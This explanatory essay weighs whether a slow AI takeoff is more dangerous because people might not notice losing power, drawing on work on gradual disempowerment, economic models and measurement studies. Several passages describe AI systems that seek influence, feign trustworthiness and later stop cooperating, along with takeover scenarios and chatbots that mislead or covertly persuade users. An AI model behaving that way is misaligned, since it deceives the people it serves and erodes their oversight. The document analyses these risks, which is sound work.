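# Is a slow AI transition more dangerous because people would not notice losing power?

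## What is claimed about slow and fast AI transitions

Researchers who study the long-term risks of AI use *takeoff* to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts years or decades, and a fast one lasts days to months. Early writing on the subject mostly described a fast takeoff, in which a single system improves itself, surpasses its makers and takes control before anyone can react. Later writing added the worry that humanity could lose control of its future by handing over one task and one decision after another, with no takeover and no moment that prompts people to resist. Others hold that a slow transition is safer because it gives people time to see problems and fix them. The disagreement is about how people would lose influence, whether they would notice, and whether noticing would lead them to put things right.

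Writers draw the line between slow and fast in different places. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, describes a slow takeoff as taking years and a fast one as taking months or even minutes. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano, who once ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at around 3%, close to the recent norm, doubling takes some 23 years. Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore be far outside ordinary economic experience. He gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

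Speed is also easy to confuse with smoothness. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes a fast takeoff from a discontinuous one (much faster than past trends suggested) and a concentrated one (where a single actor has far more powerful AI than anyone else). A takeoff can be fast and still follow past trends, with several developers having similarly powerful AI. The forecaster Tom Davidson thinks "slow takeoff" is a misnomer. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares his view to skiing down Mount Everest, where no point on the slope is much lower than the one beside it. In Davidson's model, AI went from 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. The fear that nobody will notice losing power is mainly a fear of small steps, which can still follow one another quickly.

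*Alignment* is how far an AI system or institution does what the people it serves want. An *intelligence explosion* is very rapid progress once AI does most AI research. *Gradual disempowerment*, the subject of a 2025 paper of the same name by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, is a step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states that can happen without a coordinated AI power grab. It is relative when people stay well off but control a shrinking share of what happens, perhaps while the labour share (the part of national income paid to workers) falls towards zero. It becomes absolute when people can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms. *Power concentration* is a separate danger, in which a few people gain control while most lose it.

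### Three claims about speed

Arguments about slow transitions tend to run three claims together:

- (A) A slow transition can still end in a permanent loss of human control.
- (B) A slow transition is more dangerous than a fast one, because the loss goes unnoticed.
- (C) Slowness gives people enough time to notice what is going wrong and correct it.

Claim A concerns one kind of transition, while B compares two. Someone who put the chance of disaster at 20% in a slow takeoff and 40% in a fast one would accept A and reject B. Evidence against C doesn't establish B, since a slow transition might leave people too little time and a fast one even less. A weaker version of C, that slowness helps, is consistent with A. Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once people specify which claim they mean.

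Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued along the lines of C that a slower takeoff leaves more time to work out by experiment how to make the systems safe, and more time for society to adapt. In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, two outsiders try to make the strongest case for this view, though neither fully accepts it. They argue that researchers could use each generation of models to help align the next, and that governments, which usually legislate in response to things that have already happened, would have powerful systems in front of them while there was still time to act. This reasoning supports *iterative deployment*, the practice of releasing AI in successive steps so that developers and society learn from each. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of the arguments people give about AI risk, includes the same optimistic argument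 that without a fast takeoff, society has time to observe, debate and respond.

### Christiano's two ways of failing

Christiano's March 2019 post *What failure looks like* is one of the best-known statements of claim A. He told a two-part story in place of the stereotype of a malicious system that takes its creators by surprise.

Part I starts from the fact that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly and badly for other goals. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can test many messages and keep whichever works. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is harder, because no quick signal shows success. Similarly, reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than real control over resources. Institutions already tend to pursue the more measurable goal in each pair. Christiano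 argued that machine learning widens the gap between how well people can pursue measurable goals and how well they can pursue others, because it can search an enormous number of strategies for achieving whatever someone can measure.

The measures then stop reflecting what people cared about. Companies pursue profit, at first by providing value to customers and eventually by manipulating them and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce the number of complaints by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable firms and try to use the money to change the world, while advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded.

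In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a whimper", people keep up for a while by improving bad proxies or banning the worst abuses. But the system eventually grows too complex for unaided human reasoning to fix, so the repairs are also made by trial and error, aimed at another measurable target. Large-scale attempts at reform eventually meet resistance from the combined optimisation of millions of systems. Christiano thought there may be no single point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Much of the public vaguely senses that they have, and pushes for reform without good direction. Intellectual elites sincerely disagree, since people really are getting richer and the process looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

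Many people in this story notice that something is wrong, but they don't agree on what it is and have no remedy that works. Because they do notice, the story gives claim B less support than its reputation might suggest.

Part II of *What failure looks like* adds the risk of systems that tend to extend their own influence. Training tries a vast number of behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence would score well, because doing its job well is a good way to be given more to do. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. He worried because many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, but he also thought that training, which changes systems gradually, might settle on roughly the right behaviour before a system was sophisticated enough to fake it. Once influence-seeking systems existed, rewarding systems that seem trustworthy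 would make seeming trustworthy the best strategy for gaining influence.

In Christiano's scenario, influence-seeking systems behave well early on and make themselves useful. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company runs off with money. Such a failure could be a *warning shot*, a visible and survivable accident that moves people to act. But Christiano noted that people who are good at catching small failures may never see a medium-sized one. Meanwhile, dependence on automation deepens until society could no longer recover if many systems failed together. This is a *point of no return*, after which people can no longer regain lost influence, and it may pass without any visible sign. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack sets off a cascade of failures, in which the influence-seeking systems no longer have any reason to cooperate. Christiano called this "going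 out with a bang", though he allowed for a quieter version in which military leaders one day issue an order and find that nothing happens.

Christiano wrote that these problems "are worse in worlds where progress is relatively fast", and that a fast takeoff can be a key risk factor. His point was that he remained scared "even if we have several years". He expected the same basic problems to arise in a fast enough takeoff, but inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world. He therefore supports claim A and comes close to denying claim B.

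In 2021 he described the slow failure again, to the podcast host Daniel Filan. In his default picture, humanity is like a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, sees nothing happen and can never find out whom to hold accountable. He linked the gradualness to a lack of resistance, and thought that if people did push back hard against misaligned systems, the result would look more like violent conflict. He still expected a gradual transition to be short. He estimated that one to five years would pass between AI doubling human productivity and AI making human labour obsolete, and guessed that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading proponent of fast takeoff, would see a good chance of it taking only a month.

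### Does anyone defend claim B?

None of the main texts on gradual loss of control appears to defend B outright. The closest to a defence is *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post by KR on the Effective Altruism Forum. KR thought it quite plausible that gradual adoption would lead everyone to dismiss concerns as alarmist, since each more capable system that causes no catastrophe looks like further evidence of safety. The first nuclear explosion and the first run of the CERN laboratory's particle collider were clear thresholds, and scientists checked beforehand whether crossing them might destroy the world. A danger that grows slowly has no such threshold, so researchers may take each small step without assessing its risk.

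KR added that many small risks are not necessarily safer than one large one. For example, twenty steps that each carry an independent 2% chance of disaster together carry about a 33% chance. KR still judged slow takeoff "on-the-whole safer", because engineers who move in small steps are more likely to catch a danger in time and outsiders have more time to impose controls on a reckless project.

Others argue the opposite of B. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* argues that faster change means less control, because people need time to make choices that are better than random. It compares this to stopping a car, where part of the distance depends on the driver's reaction time however good the brakes are. Getting from KR's observations to claim B would require showing that small steps reduce people's attention by more than the extra time improves their response.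 KR raised the point about attention but concluded against B.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could bring about human extinction or an unrecoverable decline, based on cause rather than speed. On the *decisive* hypothesis, a single source, typically a superintelligent system, causes an abrupt, large-scale event that affects everything at once. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, many AI systems each damage some part of society, and these smaller disruptions interact and weaken its resilience until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

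Kasirzadeh's illustration is a "perfect storm" set in 2040. Its ingredients, labelled MISTER, are manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and the infringement of rights. Fabricated media have made public argument nearly impossible, and automation has removed almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of this is fatal alone, but then an AI-driven cyberattack brings down power grids on three continents and markets collapse. Distrust from earlier years prevents a common response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

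Kasirzadeh likens this to a frog in slowly heating water and to climate change, in which each emission seems minor. The comparison cannot settle whether people really miss slow change in this way, which is an empirical question. The scenario itself gives B little support, because it ends in a catastrophe nobody could overlook and part of the harm comes from companies adopting AI too quickly for workers to retrain. Kasirzadeh does not specify how long the pathway takes.

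Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic damage showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can travel fast, but much weaker evidence that recovery would be impossible, because the world did recover from it.

The accumulative idea has since appeared in risk taxonomies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has a category for gradual loss of control, which it defines almost in Kasirzadeh's terms and illustrates with AI displacing human labour until people cannot afford to live. Pairing this definition with this example blurs the difference between accumulative risk, which ends with a trigger and a collapse, and gradual disempowerment, which could happen entirely within a booming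 economy, without any crisis, and would be much harder to notice.

### How long "slow" might be in late 2026

Most of these arguments date from years when a slow takeoff seemed likely to leave a good deal of time. Recent forecasts leave less. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, showed AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within the year 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found measurable progress running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would have put that takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. By April, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts only slightly in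 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The change in November was much sharper. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the developer Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4%. All of them now think it likely that a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive in 2027. By this they mean AI so good that a company would sooner dismiss its whole human research staff than do without it. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

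Lifland and colleagues' methods give different dates for the superhuman researcher. Extending a trend in how much AI speeds up research staff gives mid-2028, while their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027. Much of the evidence comes from one company. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, though Lifland and colleagues urge the industry to do so.

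If they are roughly right, the takeoff would probably count as fast on Christiano's economic test, because world output would hardly have time to double over four years before it first doubled in one. A "slow" takeoff of two or three years would fit inside one American presidential term. Christiano's "whimper" scenario also requires AI to be widely used in companies, police forces and legislatures, and he expected such broad deployment to be less likely the faster the takeoff. A very short takeoff might therefore end before the gradual loss of influence had really begun, unless people went on losing influence afterwards as offices and ministries adopted capabilities the systems already had.

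## How people could lose power without anyone taking it

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people keep institutions roughly in line with their interests in two ways. They do it explicitly by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly because economies, cultures and states have never been able to run without them. A dictator who holds no elections still needs farmers, clerks and soldiers, and so can't let too many of them starve or revolt. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this implicit protection because nobody has seen a society without it. If AI did most work better and more cheaply than people, that protection would disappear, and votes and purchases would count for less too.

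Every AI system could do what its owner asked while society gradually drifted away from what people want. But this argument requires AI to keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share.

### From the payroll to the state

Suppose an insurer replaces its claims staff with AI, which is cheaper and works all night. Its rivals do the same. Soon even the managers who check the AI's decisions look like a needless cost, because a competitor that skips the checks settles claims faster. Students stop training for the job and employers stop teaching it, so the switch speeds up before the technology is finished. Kulveit and colleagues expect pressures like these across the economy.

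Household spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and most households get their money by working. If wages disappear and nothing replaces them, companies have less reason to produce what households want and more reason to produce what other companies and their AI systems need. Workers also can't use strikes to pressure employers who no longer need their labor.

The insurer can spend money persuading the public and lawmakers that all this is progress. Kulveit and colleagues also see a deeper change in culture. In their view, ideas and customs spread by copying, and until now only people could do the copying, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. Once AI systems write, recommend and discuss much of what people read, a harmful idea could spread without healthy human followers. A small early example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile persona that appeared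 in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts ended up in the training data for later models, and other companies' models could then adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting.

As taxes on AI companies replace taxes on wages, the government depends less on a healthy, educated workforce. States once extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Human police and soldiers can also refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising, and a government that replaces them with AI no longer has to worry about that. Politicians ask AI which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing ones mean. Elections continue, but less depends on them. The government then has little reason to help the insurer's former staff, but it has a reason to help the insurer because it is competing with other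 countries.

### Repairs that move the problem

Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would keep households spending, but citizens would then depend on the government for their living while the government no longer depended on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would give the state more economic leverage over its citizens and leave them with less over the state. Other remedies have similar drawbacks. Regulating AI-made culture to protect people gives the government power over what they read, and giving voters more direct control makes the government more vulnerable to AI's influence on voters' opinions.

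Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a "token tax", a percentage surcharge on the price of using AI models. Tokens are the small chunks of text by which developers bill for their models. The revenue would go to the customer's country, wherever the model runs. They want the tax passed while governments still have an incentive to look after citizens. But the tax would itself make governments depend on AI for revenue instead of on their citizens' work, which is what worries Kulveit and colleagues.

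Tom Davidson suggested a way around this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his August 2025 response to the paper. The state could use AI taxes to give everyone some capital, then legally require them to keep it invested and live on the returns. Their income would not depend on a government renewing it each year, though they would still need a government willing to protect their property.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, thinks a basic income could also make politics more bitter. When people create their own wealth, he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin, one person's success takes little from others. If everyone lives off a fixed pot, each group gains by arguing that others deserve less. He also expects that if 30% or 40% of people had no job and plenty of time to protest, governments would restrict protest to keep functioning. Wiblin saw a tension in people losing their rights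 because they had become such effective activists. Duvenaud agreed that he meant this, but conceded that people might instead win a bigger pot for everyone.

### The intelligence curse and the oil states

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies invest in ordinary people because those people bring in money or can threaten their hold on power. A state that builds schools gets workers who earn more and pay more tax. A *rentier state*, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil, gets no such return, and many resource-rich countries have neglected their people. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect because it would remove two limits on this neglect. Oil states still need some people to staff the army, the ministries and the wells, and they have a reason to build up other industries because oil runs out.

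Drago and Laine's own evidence shows that outcomes vary widely among resource-rich autocracies. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine take these figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that threats of revolt pushed rulers such as Oman's to share the money. Irwin and colleagues write that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record.

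Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and has saved more than $300,000 per citizen. It was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. If the same pattern held for AI, the United States would be safer than China.

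Drago and Laine accept that strong democratic institutions can break the curse. They doubt that Oman's route would remain available, because a state with AI surveillance and cheap drones could spot and crush a revolt, and a ruler who gave in could later take the concessions back. That worry is reasonable, but it goes beyond the evidence from the oil states. Their history suggests that a government that doesn't need its people's work has one less reason to treat them well, but that other reasons are sometimes enough.

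### What happens to wages

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the economic part of the chain. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can. The paper divides human work into tiny tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine needs to do each one. In the model, machines first take over the tasks that need the least. Because the tasks complement one another, early automation makes the remaining human work more valuable and raises wages. Later, too many workers compete for too few tasks, labour stops being scarce, and a worker earns only what an equivalent unit of capital earns. This can happen well before machines can do everything.

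What happens to wages depends largely on whether human tasks have a maximum difficulty. If they do, because the brain's computing power is finite, machines eventually reach that maximum and wages collapse however much people save. When full automation takes 20 years, wages grow slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are over. When it takes five years, they collapse after about three. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, the wage falls by nearly two-thirds, from about 1.4 units to 0.5, in an economy that goes on to grow by 18% a year.

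If some harder task always remains, wages depend on the speed of automation. Automation pushes wages down, while investment in new machines pushes them up by making workers scarce again. For one standard distribution of task difficulty, and the same parameter values, wages rise for ever as long as the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 18% a year. If it shrinks faster, wages fall to the floor and stay there. In the business-as-usual scenario, the share shrinks by 1% a year, and wages and output both grow by about 2%. If a sudden burst of automation is followed by slower progress, wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year.

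Korinek and Suh found that even the business-as-usual result is fragile. If a tenth of income goes to something in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25. Society could counter this by reserving some jobs, such as priest or judge, for people. Slower automation therefore helps workers in this model, sometimes permanently, but it only delays the fall in wages if machines can eventually do everything. For wages, this supports claim A (a slow transition can still end badly) and counts against claim B (it is worse than a fast one).

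Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more hopeful about wages but just as pessimistic about the labour share. He assumes that AI can do any work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. AI then takes over all "bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy, without which growth would stall. People may keep "supplementary" work, such as hospitality or live performance, if replacing them isn't worth the computing power. Restrepo offers this only as a possibility for "much of today's work", although Fortune (2026) reported it as an argument that most human work won't be automated.

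Whatever work people keep, their pay can't exceed what it would cost to have AI do it. That ceiling stays put while the economy grows with computing power, so once AI does all the bottleneck work,

labour share ≤ H / (Q + H)

where Q is the world's total computing power and H is the amount needed to reproduce all human work. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for one brain and about 10²¹ for all the world's computers. With eight billion people, total computing power would have to grow between roughly 100,000 and 10 million times before the limit fell to a half. At 10⁵⁴ operations per second, one estimate of what is possible in the long run, labour's share would be practically nothing.

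In Restrepo's model, total wages still end up at least as high as before AGI. He reasons that workers could in principle withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they always had, so a competitive economy must pay them at least that much as a group, though individual workers can still lose. He assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If workers in the zone also need land or energy, they have to outbid the AI economy for them, and total wages are no longer guaranteed to stay as high. This assumption probably explains much of his disagreement with Korinek and Suh. In their model, workers need machines to be productive, and the return on capital roughly triples once machines can do everything, so workers could no longer afford the machines they used before.

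Both models either start from AGI or end with it. Economists who look only at the next decade often expect far less. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, assuming companies would find it profitable to automate only about 5% of tasks in that time. Irwin and colleagues cite a 2026 White House report in which estimates of AI's effect on world GDP run from 1% to 45%. The report calls the low estimates unlikely because AI investment had already raised American GDP by 1.3% in the first half of 2025. But spending on data centres doesn't show that AI is replacing workers. The low estimates are better seen as forecasts for a world in which AI does a small share of the work, and they offer little reassurance if it comes to do nearly all of it.

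### Who would own the machines?

Davidson's objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is mainly that a falling labour share means a rising share for capital, which people own. He accepts that human wages may vanish, but if AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, who can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, competition among endless copies should drive those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments can tax whatever is left. People with money would also decide which culture sells. A few people would end up with most of the wealth, which is power concentration. Davidson couldn't see how the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would lose power as well, especially with truthful AI advisers to warn them.

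He guessed, without giving a calculation, that all humans losing power despite aligned AI was about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also tried to make the strongest case against his own view. In that scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them, companies stop selling models that give unwelcome warnings, and executives come to believe their own marketing, so even the powerful lack honest advice. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still improbable.

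Part of the dispute is about what "aligned" means. Jan Kulveit replied that his argument holds if it means only that AI does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts tolerably well. If it means that AI does what humanity would want on careful reflection, he agrees with Davidson. He also asked whom a government's AI would serve. If it served the president personally, the country would have become a dictatorship. If it served the state as an institution, officials might end up approving decisions they no longer controlled. Davidson asked why those officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals.

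Kulveit answered that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. A commenter defending him added that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. People without wages would all be in the pensioner's position. The commenter also said that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. But another commenter noted that these investment rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so they mainly favour the humans who are allowed to invest.

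Ownership can also become nominal. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the King's name, Kulveit noted, but the King has almost no say in how the money is spent. A commenter objected that kings didn't lose power quietly, since opponents beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II. That would make the British monarchy a better analogy for a violent takeover than for a quiet loss of power. Duvenaud gave Wiblin the example of English aristocrats, who owned the land and had political connections but largely missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. However, the aristocrats lost ground to other people, so the example fits Davidson's prediction of power concentration as well as it fits Duvenaud's.

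Kulveit's reply on culture is stronger. Davidson treats people's preferences as fixed and asks who can pay to satisfy them, but culture largely determines those preferences. Kulveit gave the example of people in India and Pakistan who have very little money but influence right-wing debate in America through anonymous social media accounts. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems producing the culture. But human ownership doesn't stop companies that compete for attention from publishing clickbait. It is uncertain how far AI-made culture would turn people against their own interests. One commenter thought that even if pro-human groups paid for only 1% of content, they could make it as engaging as the rest, and people might prefer it.

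One of the paper's authors also challenged the idea that powerful people would protect their position. Some might accept a century of wealth in exchange for letting their AI do as it pleased afterwards, and others would have to make similar bargains to keep up. Davidson thought a few leaders who dealt with one another repeatedly, with AI to help them negotiate, could avoid this. Neither side estimated how strong the competitive pressure would be or gave a worked example of a choice that would lead the last human owners to lose control.

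Duvenaud admitted to Wiblin that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans wouldn't go on collecting a small share of the wealth forever. He first expects a long, comfortable period in which goods and services get cheaper and there is little competition between machines and people. He expects the danger to come later, when the machine economy has grown enough to make land or energy scarce and housing a family is no longer the most productive use of an acre. But he doesn't think this gradual process is likely to finish. He thinks the most likely outcome is that people lose some of their influence gradually, then lose the rest through an alignment failure or a much faster takeover.

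## Would people notice the loss?

Kulveit and colleagues consider the obvious objection that people would see what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They answer "Not necessarily", but most of their explanation concerns coordination. Companies that gain from replacing people would lobby for it, and states would gain new influence over culture, which could make it harder for people to organise. These are reasons why people who see the problem might still fail to stop it, but they don't show that people would fail to see it.

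People might also fail to notice the loss for other reasons. Growth can hide it, since people who are getting richer have little reason to ask who is in charge, and in Korinek and Suh's model even wages rise at first. Each step also helps whoever takes it. A town council that lets AI draft its budget may get a better budget, and it never holds a vote on whether to stop governing. Hochman (2026) argues in *AI may not take over the world* that people steadily give up privacy, freedom and judgment because AI's answers keep looking better. People may also judge change against the recent past and forget how much influence they once had. Researchers have tested whether people's sense of what is normal shifts this way, though they studied weather, not AI.

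### Frogs and the weather

Kasirzadeh's story of a frog that stays in water as it is slowly heated to boiling would be poor evidence about people even if it were true. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that an intact frog tried to escape when the water reached about 25 °C, while a frog whose brain he had removed stayed put. A few later experimenters reported that intact frogs would stay if the heating was slow enough, but modern zoologists reject the story.

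In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019), Moore, Obradovich and colleagues tested whether people react less to unusual weather after several years of it. They used 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States, made between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the posts that mentioned the weather and compared the temperature with the 1981–1990 average for that place and time of year. They could test this because some counties had warmed or cooled much more than others since the 1980s.

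An unusually cold week in a cold season prompted extra comment at first, but after more than five years of similar cold, people no longer remarked on it. Comment on unusually hot, humid weeks faded even faster, though those estimates are less precise. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, especially two to four years earlier. Under a high-emissions projection for this century, about a quarter of years would seem cooler than expected to people whose baseline shifted this way.

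Moore and colleagues tested whether people had adapted to the new temperatures by measuring the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still worsened mood after five to ten years of exposure, so people had stopped talking about something that still made them unhappy.

Speed would matter if people judged their own influence in the same way. If their influence fell steadily by 40 points on some scale over 40 years, and they always compared the present with five years ago, they would never see a gap of more than five points, whereas they would see the full 40 points if the fall took five years. This supports one part of claim B, that slowness can hide a loss, but it also suggests that the change would have to be very slow. The two- or three-year transition in recent forecasts would be over before people's sense of normal had caught up.

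The comparison is limited because people feel the cold directly but may feel nothing when a ministry starts relying on AI. A loss of influence could therefore be easier to miss than a change in the weather. However, people can know about a change without remarking on it. Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* noted that the Twitter data don't show whether people changed their minds about climate change, which depends on many things, including their politics. People who have got used to warm winters can still look up the temperature record, but there is no comparable record of human influence.

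### What researchers can measure now

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures that could help reveal a loss of human power. For the economy, they would track the shares of GDP going to labour and to AI, the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. They would also measure how much of the culture people consume is made by AI. For the state, they would track how complex laws become, since people lose control of laws they can't understand. They would also track AI's role in courts, policy-making and security, and whether democratic pressure still changes what governments do.

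Statisticians already publish something close to the first of these. International Business Times reported in December 2026 that the pay and benefits of American employees came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, which put 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This figure is not directly comparable with the one from Kulveit and colleagues, who put labour's share of GDP at about 60%. Broader measures of the labour share usually include an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work, and may divide by a different total. The gap between the two figures therefore does not show that workers lost ten points in under two years. No one has established that AI caused the recent fall, and the employee share has drifted down, with interruptions, since about 1970.

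Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked more directly at people handing over their judgment. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written the gradual disempowerment paper. The team examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another graded the rest on whether they could leave users with false beliefs, lead them to adopt moral judgments that weren't really theirs, or have them act against their own values.

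Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 cases daily. Less severe cases were much more common where people discussed their private lives. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of this kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

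Users noticed some of these harms and missed others. People who sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written often regretted it, and some came back to complain that "it wasn't me". Most people who had adopted a false belief kept believing it. Sharma and colleagues found a similar split in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations with a moderate or severe risk and to those in which they had visibly adopted a false belief. They gave much lower ratings when they had acted against their own values. People know something has gone wrong when they have a row with an ex-partner, but they may not notice that a belief is false, because it can feel the same as a true one.

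In the same ratings data, the share of risky conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. Better models could also have raised the share without any change in the risky conversations themselves, because users would have had fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about.

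These findings are about individuals. Someone who wrongly believes that a neighbour is spying on them hasn't lost any influence over the economy or the state. Sharma and colleagues suggest that individual effects could be linked to that wider loss of influence if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the people in those teams defer too much to the AI. Their data can't test this, because they cover separate conversations and don't show what most users did next.

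### Could AI talk people out of noticing?

People might also fail to object because AI had changed their minds. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second and third used an ordinary chatbot, but the third then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

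Eight weeks is short compared with a transition that lasts years, and people's views on one economic policy may behave differently from their general attitude to AI. Even so, the experiment counts against the idea that chatbots could easily hide a loss of power by secretly influencing people.

In open persuasion, however, AI beat professional canvassers and champion debaters in four experiments with 18,978 conversations, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for charity. Much of the advantage came from supplying more information faster. After coaching, human experts could tie with an AI limited to writing at human speed and length.

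But AI can persuade people in conversation only if they are willing to talk to it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found no evidence that the persuasive power AI showed in these studies had carried over to the real world. For now, the more plausible worry is that open arguments for handing more decisions to AI will convince people. They would notice the change but not regard it as a loss.

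### Why people might notice

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. In Jedlička's view, Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes feedback that worsens the danger but neglects feedback that would limit it, such as public anger. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. More recently, people have gone on hunger strike over AI and tried to sabotage its training data, and Hollywood writers have gone on strike for rules on its use. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

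Jedlička also cites *reactance*, people's tendency to fight back when they sense a threat to their freedom. An AI that seems to watch them or tell them what to do could provoke this response. Fear of what AI might become could disrupt society before that AI arrives, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

The historical examples are better evidence that people notice a loss of power than that they successfully resist it. The Luddites knew which machines threatened their work, yet Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. A loom is also easier to blame than a gradual change in how a ministry makes decisions. Jedlička concedes that the gradual scenarios could unfold for a long time before unrest broke out, seemingly from nowhere. People may also recognise a technology's dangers only once they depend on it, as happened with fossil fuels.

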